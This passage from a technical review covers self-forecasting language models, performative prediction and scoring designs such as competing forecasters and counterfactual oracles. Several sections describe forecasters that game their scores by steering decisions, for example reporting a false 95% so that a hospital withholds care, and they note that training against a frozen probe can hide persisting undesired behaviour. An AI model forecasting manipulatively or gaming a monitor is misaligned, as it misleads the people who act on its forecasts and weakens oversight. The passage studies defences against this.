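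Levy and colleagues computed all the labels from runs of the model. For consistency, they ran it ten times on each prompt. If c of n usable runs end in the same answer, each of those runs gets the label (c − 1)/(n − 1), the share of the other runs that agree with it. Seven matching answers out of ten give 0.67. For sensitivity, they removed one part of the prompt at a time, such as a single piece of evidence, and ran the model ten more times after each removal. If the frequency of the original answer falls from r₀ to r₁, the label is (r₀ − r₁)/r₀, so a fall from 90% to 36% gives 0.6. They kept only prompts on which at least 70% of the original runs agreed, because otherwise random variation could look like an effect of the removal.

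The forecaster starts as a copy of the target model with a small output network added, and training adjusts all of the forecaster's weights. The table gives rank correlations between forecasts and labels for OLMo-3-7B-Think on word problems, factual claims and logic puzzles.

| Forecaster | Sensitivity | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Trained copy of OLMo | 0.731 | 0.571 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, reading the same run | 0.690 | 0.308 |
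| GPT-5.4, reading the same run | 0.672 | 0.305 |
| OLMo itself, untrained, reading its own run | 0.226 | 0.159 |
| Same design, trained from random weights | 0.534 | 0.477 |
| OLMo's weights fixed, only the output network trained | 0.245 | 0.475 |

(The last two figures in each column come from a separate comparison, in which the trained copy scored 0.723 and 0.568.)

The trained copy beat two much larger models while using less than a ten-thousandth of their estimated compute. Its lead on sensitivity is small, and its lead on consistency depends on the material. On logic puzzles it scored 0.627, while neither larger model exceeded 0.245. On factual claims Claude did slightly better, and on word problems no forecaster did well. Leaving out the reasoning text lowers the correlation for consistency from 0.568 to 0.316. For sensitivity the drop is only from 0.723 to 0.714, though Levy and colleagues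 describe it as substantial too.

They also conclude that a good forecaster has to start from the target's own weights. Their experiment doesn't establish this, because they compared those weights only with random ones. Starting from another pretrained model's weights might have worked just as well.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, made the missing comparison on related tasks. In one task, the forecaster predicted whether removing a hint would change Qwen3-8B's answer, and to what. A trained copy of Qwen3-8B got both parts right 83.4% of the time, and a trained Llama-3.1-8B did so 58.1% of the time. In another, the forecaster described what kind of text activates a given feature inside Llama-3.1-8B. Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.2 out of 100 and Qwen3-8B scored 70.3, but the older Llama-3-8B scored 77.0. A closely related model can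 therefore be as good a starting point as the target itself, at least when the forecaster receives the target's internal states directly and has similar internal states of its own.

### When the target changes

Li and colleagues treat the target as fixed and train only the explainer. They acknowledge that this is not strictly self-explanation, because training changes the explainer's own outputs, but they consider explaining the original model more useful.

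If the target is frozen and nobody acts on the forecast, the response function is constant, so f(p) = q for every p. Exactly one forecast is then true, retraining reaches it in one round, and a proper scoring rule rewards honesty. The developer can also get this benefit from ordinary self-prediction training by deploying the original model and using the trained copy only to answer questions about the original. Blandfort and Pawar's trained Qwen, for example, forecast the original's behaviour better than its own.

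This is enough for someone auditing a fixed release, or for a developer who will keep one version in service for months, but not for a developer who keeps training the model. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, forecasts could follow a change in behaviour because both came from the same weights. A separate copy's weights do not change when the target is updated, so it keeps forecasting the old version's behaviour, apart from whatever it can pick up from the new version's reasoning. Levy and colleagues did not test their forecasters on an updated target.

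Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, measured how quickly a related kind of forecaster loses accuracy as the model it forecasts keeps training. They trained probes to predict which questions a model would answer correctly, then applied them to later versions from the same training run. One probe is a small separate network that reads the current version's internal states. Given a question the model usually gets right and one it usually gets wrong, this probe ranked the former higher 76% of the time initially and 75% at the end of the run (chance is 50%). The other probe, a set of small additions to the model's own weights, fell from 67% to 57% because the weights it was built to modify had changed.

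Even the better probe underestimated a sudden drop in performance. When Liu and colleagues added random noise to a model's weights, the model's success rate fell from 49.8% to 29.2%, but the probe's average forecast fell only from 51.6% to 45.6%. The probe still ranked the questions about as well as before, so checking the ranking alone would not have revealed this error.

Separation also fails if the developer trains the target model to get more favourable forecasts. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) warns that a frozen probe's score can improve while the undesired behaviour persists, and refits the probe after each update to the model.

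The number of runs needed for refitting depends on the labels. Levy and colleagues' consistency labels took about 45,000 runs. Sensitivity labels need ten runs for every part of every prompt, which would come to more than three million if the training prompts had as many parts as the test prompts.

A removable adapter might avoid much of this work. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) takes many versions of one model, each fine-tuned to show a known behaviour, and trains a single set of added weights that makes any of them describe its own behaviour. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes applying such an adapter to a version outside the training set. Training the adapter causes no drift, because the developer can switch it off for ordinary work. When it is on, it works with the current version's weights. But the adapter is trained on behaviours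 that researchers implanted deliberately, whereas an ordinary update may slightly change many tendencies that nobody has labelled.

### A forecast for each decision

Giving the forecaster separate weights doesn't help when people act on the forecast. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives the example of an intensive-care unit that provides extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it.

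| Forecast | Extra care? | Actual risk | Expected squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | No | 90% | 0.58 |
| 70% | No | 90% | 0.13 |
| 71% | Yes | 20% | 0.42 |
| 90% | Yes | 20% | 0.65 |

No forecast is accurate, so retraining keeps moving the forecast back and forth across the threshold. A forecaster that maximizes its score will predict exactly 70%, the highest forecast that doesn't trigger extra care, and 90% of these patients will die.

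The hospital could instead ask for two forecasts, one for each decision. Forecasts of 90% without extra care and 20% with it are then both correct, whatever the hospital does. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) states when this works in general. If we know only which things influence which, a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist if and only if the condition blocks every path from the forecast to the outcome. In the hospital, this means the forecast must affect patients only through the decision about extra care. If it also discouraged the nurses, the condition would have to include that too.

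A single forecaster still has a reason to mislead the hospital. If it reports both risks honestly, the hospital provides care and the expected loss is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. If it instead reports 90% without care and 95% with it, the hospital withholds care and the expected loss falls to 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The false 95% forecast is never scored, because no patient receives care. Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can avoid this problem for a single forecaster if the decision-maker always picks the option that looks best.

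### Competing forecasters

Hudson's solution is to score two or more forecasters against each other. With two forecasters and the squared loss, the first one's score is its rival's loss minus its own. Both losses contain the same unpredictability term, q(1 − q), so it cancels:

score of forecaster 1 = (p₂ − q)² − (p₁ − q)².

Neither forecaster can now gain by steering the hospital towards the more predictable outcome, since its rival would gain just as much.

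When the forecasters disagree, the hospital in Hudson's main version takes the most favourable forecast for each option and then picks the best option. Suppose the first forecaster puts the risk with care at 95% and the second puts it at 20%. The hospital uses the 20% and provides care, and the first forecaster scores −0.56. If both say 95%, the hospital withholds care and both score zero, but either could score 0.56 by switching to 20%, so this is not an equilibrium. A forecaster also loses by understating the risk without care. If one puts it at 10%, the hospital withholds care, and that forecaster scores −0.64 against an honest rival.

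Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the decision-maker takes the best option and the forecasts for that option are honest. Only zero-sum scores of this kind achieve this result without favouring particular outcomes, so honest conditional forecasts are unlikely to arise by accident.

The proof assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. Two copies of one model might share a mistake, and the competition would not reveal it. Each forecaster must also care only about maximizing its own score. The decision-maker must stick to the rule even when that means ignoring half the forecasts. With only two forecasters, it can average the forecasts instead if its preferences meet a standard condition. The forecasters lose nothing by being honest about options the decision-maker doesn't choose, but they usually gain nothing either. Choosing at random among the acceptable options gives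 them a reason to be honest about all of those.

The options must also be specific enough. If a diner asks only which restaurant to visit, the forecast can still influence what they order. Listing every detail creates a huge number of options, but Hudson shows that the decision-maker can repeatedly split them in half and ask which half to keep, which takes about ten comparisons for a thousand options.

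Hudson tested the method in a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, using networks whose training took account of how their forecasts affected the decision. Without competition, the forecasts became more accurate for the chosen action but less accurate overall, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving early. With competition, both accuracy and results kept rising. A second experiment used networks that had already learned to manipulate the decision. Making a network compete with a frozen copy of itself that gave identical forecasts worked about as well as a stop-gradient on the decision, as expected from the formula, because the two give nearly the same gradient. Competition between two slightly different forecasts from one network removed the manipulation faster and more completely.

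Boeken and colleagues suggest another way to remove the reward for predictability: scoring an unbiased estimate of the squared gap between the forecast p and the actual probability q. For a yes-or-no question with two independent outcomes y and y′, the product (p − y)(p − y′) averages exactly (p − q)². A developer can easily get two outcomes by running a language model twice, whereas a hospital can't treat the same patient twice. With this score, the false forecast of 95% would score the same as an honest one.

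None of this prevents drift through shared weights. To prevent it, the forecast would have to be about what a model with exactly the current weights will do, so that its target stays fixed.

### Forecasts that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed hiding some forecasts and scoring only those. They were concerned with an "oracle", a very capable AI system that can only answer questions but might manipulate people through its answers. In their design, a random event E occasionally hides the answer from everyone. An automated system then waits for the outcome F and scores the answer. If people do read the answer, the oracle gets no reward. Its reward is therefore

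R = I_E · S(F, o),

where o is the answer, S is a proper scoring rule, and I_E is 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 otherwise. The best answer is the expected value of F given that nobody reads it. Since a hidden answer can't affect F, the oracle has nothing to gain from a self-fulfilling prophecy.

In *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, Wei Dai (2019) describes counterfactual oracles in terms of ordinary machine learning. The system learns from a random sample of cases, not from those in which people use its answers.

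Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on a small network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If the forecast was hidden from investors, a company earned a fixed profit. If investors saw it, the company earned 70% of that profit plus 60% of the forecast. The network's error on hidden forecasts fell to zero, but its error on published ones did not. For a company with a fixed profit of 6, the network learns to forecast 6, and publishing this raises the profit to 7.8. The only forecast that would come true after publication is 10.5.

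Such a forecast can still be useful. In the intensive-care unit, patients with hidden forecasts would get no extra care, so the forecaster would learn to predict a 90% risk. When the hospital reads this forecast, it provides extra care, and the risk falls to 20%. The published forecast is false, but the hospital can use it to see what would happen without the extra care. However, patients whose forecasts stay hidden go without care that would have saved most of them. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant that hides forecasts only inside the system's planning model, but its answers are only as good as that model.

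The design also requires that an automated system be able to score the answer, so a question about whether a treatment works is useful only if someone tries the treatment when the answer is hidden. Nobody may put the same question to a second oracle after the first answer is hidden, because the first oracle would then be forecasting a world in which people read the second one's answer.

The design doesn't help when forecasts influence behaviour through shared weights. In Binder and colleagues' experiment, and in Blandfort and Pawar's, the training forecasts were already effectively unread, because the model produced them in separate conversations and neither it nor anyone else acted on them before the researchers measured its behaviour. The behaviour still drifted, because training on the forecasts also updated the weights that produce the behaviour. Extending the design to weights would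 mean scoring the forecasts against a copy of the model that never receives those updates, which again freezes the target. The trained model would then describe what it would have done without the training, just as the network in the profit experiment describes companies whose investors have seen no forecast.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, avoid hidden cases by training only on a fixed dataset, so the consequences of a published prediction never affect training. Their predictor can still influence its readers, and several answers might each come true if published. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) proposes reporting a set of estimates so that the forecaster doesn't choose among such answers, but readers would still react to the set.

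### Which influence each design stops

| Design | Through shared weights | Through the model's context | Through people or programs that act on the forecast | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate forecaster, frozen target | Stopped | Stopped if the target never sees the forecast | Not stopped | Out of date after an update |
| Removable adapter | Stopped while the adapter is off | Stopped if the target never sees the forecast | Not stopped | Needs many versions with known behaviour |
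| Conditional forecasts from competing forecasters | Not stopped | Not stopped | Decisions still depend on the forecasts, but misleading forecasts no longer pay | All options must be listed, and the forecasters must be well informed |
| Scoring only unread forecasts | Not stopped | Stopped for the scored forecasts | Stopped for the scored forecasts | Forecasts may be false once someone reads them |

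A developer who faces several of these influences has to combine designs. For example, to decide whether a person should approve each use of a tool, the developer could have two forecasters with their own weights each estimate the rate of misuse with and without approval. The developer could score the forecasters against each other and keep their forecasts out of the target's context, but would still have to collect new records after every update to the target.
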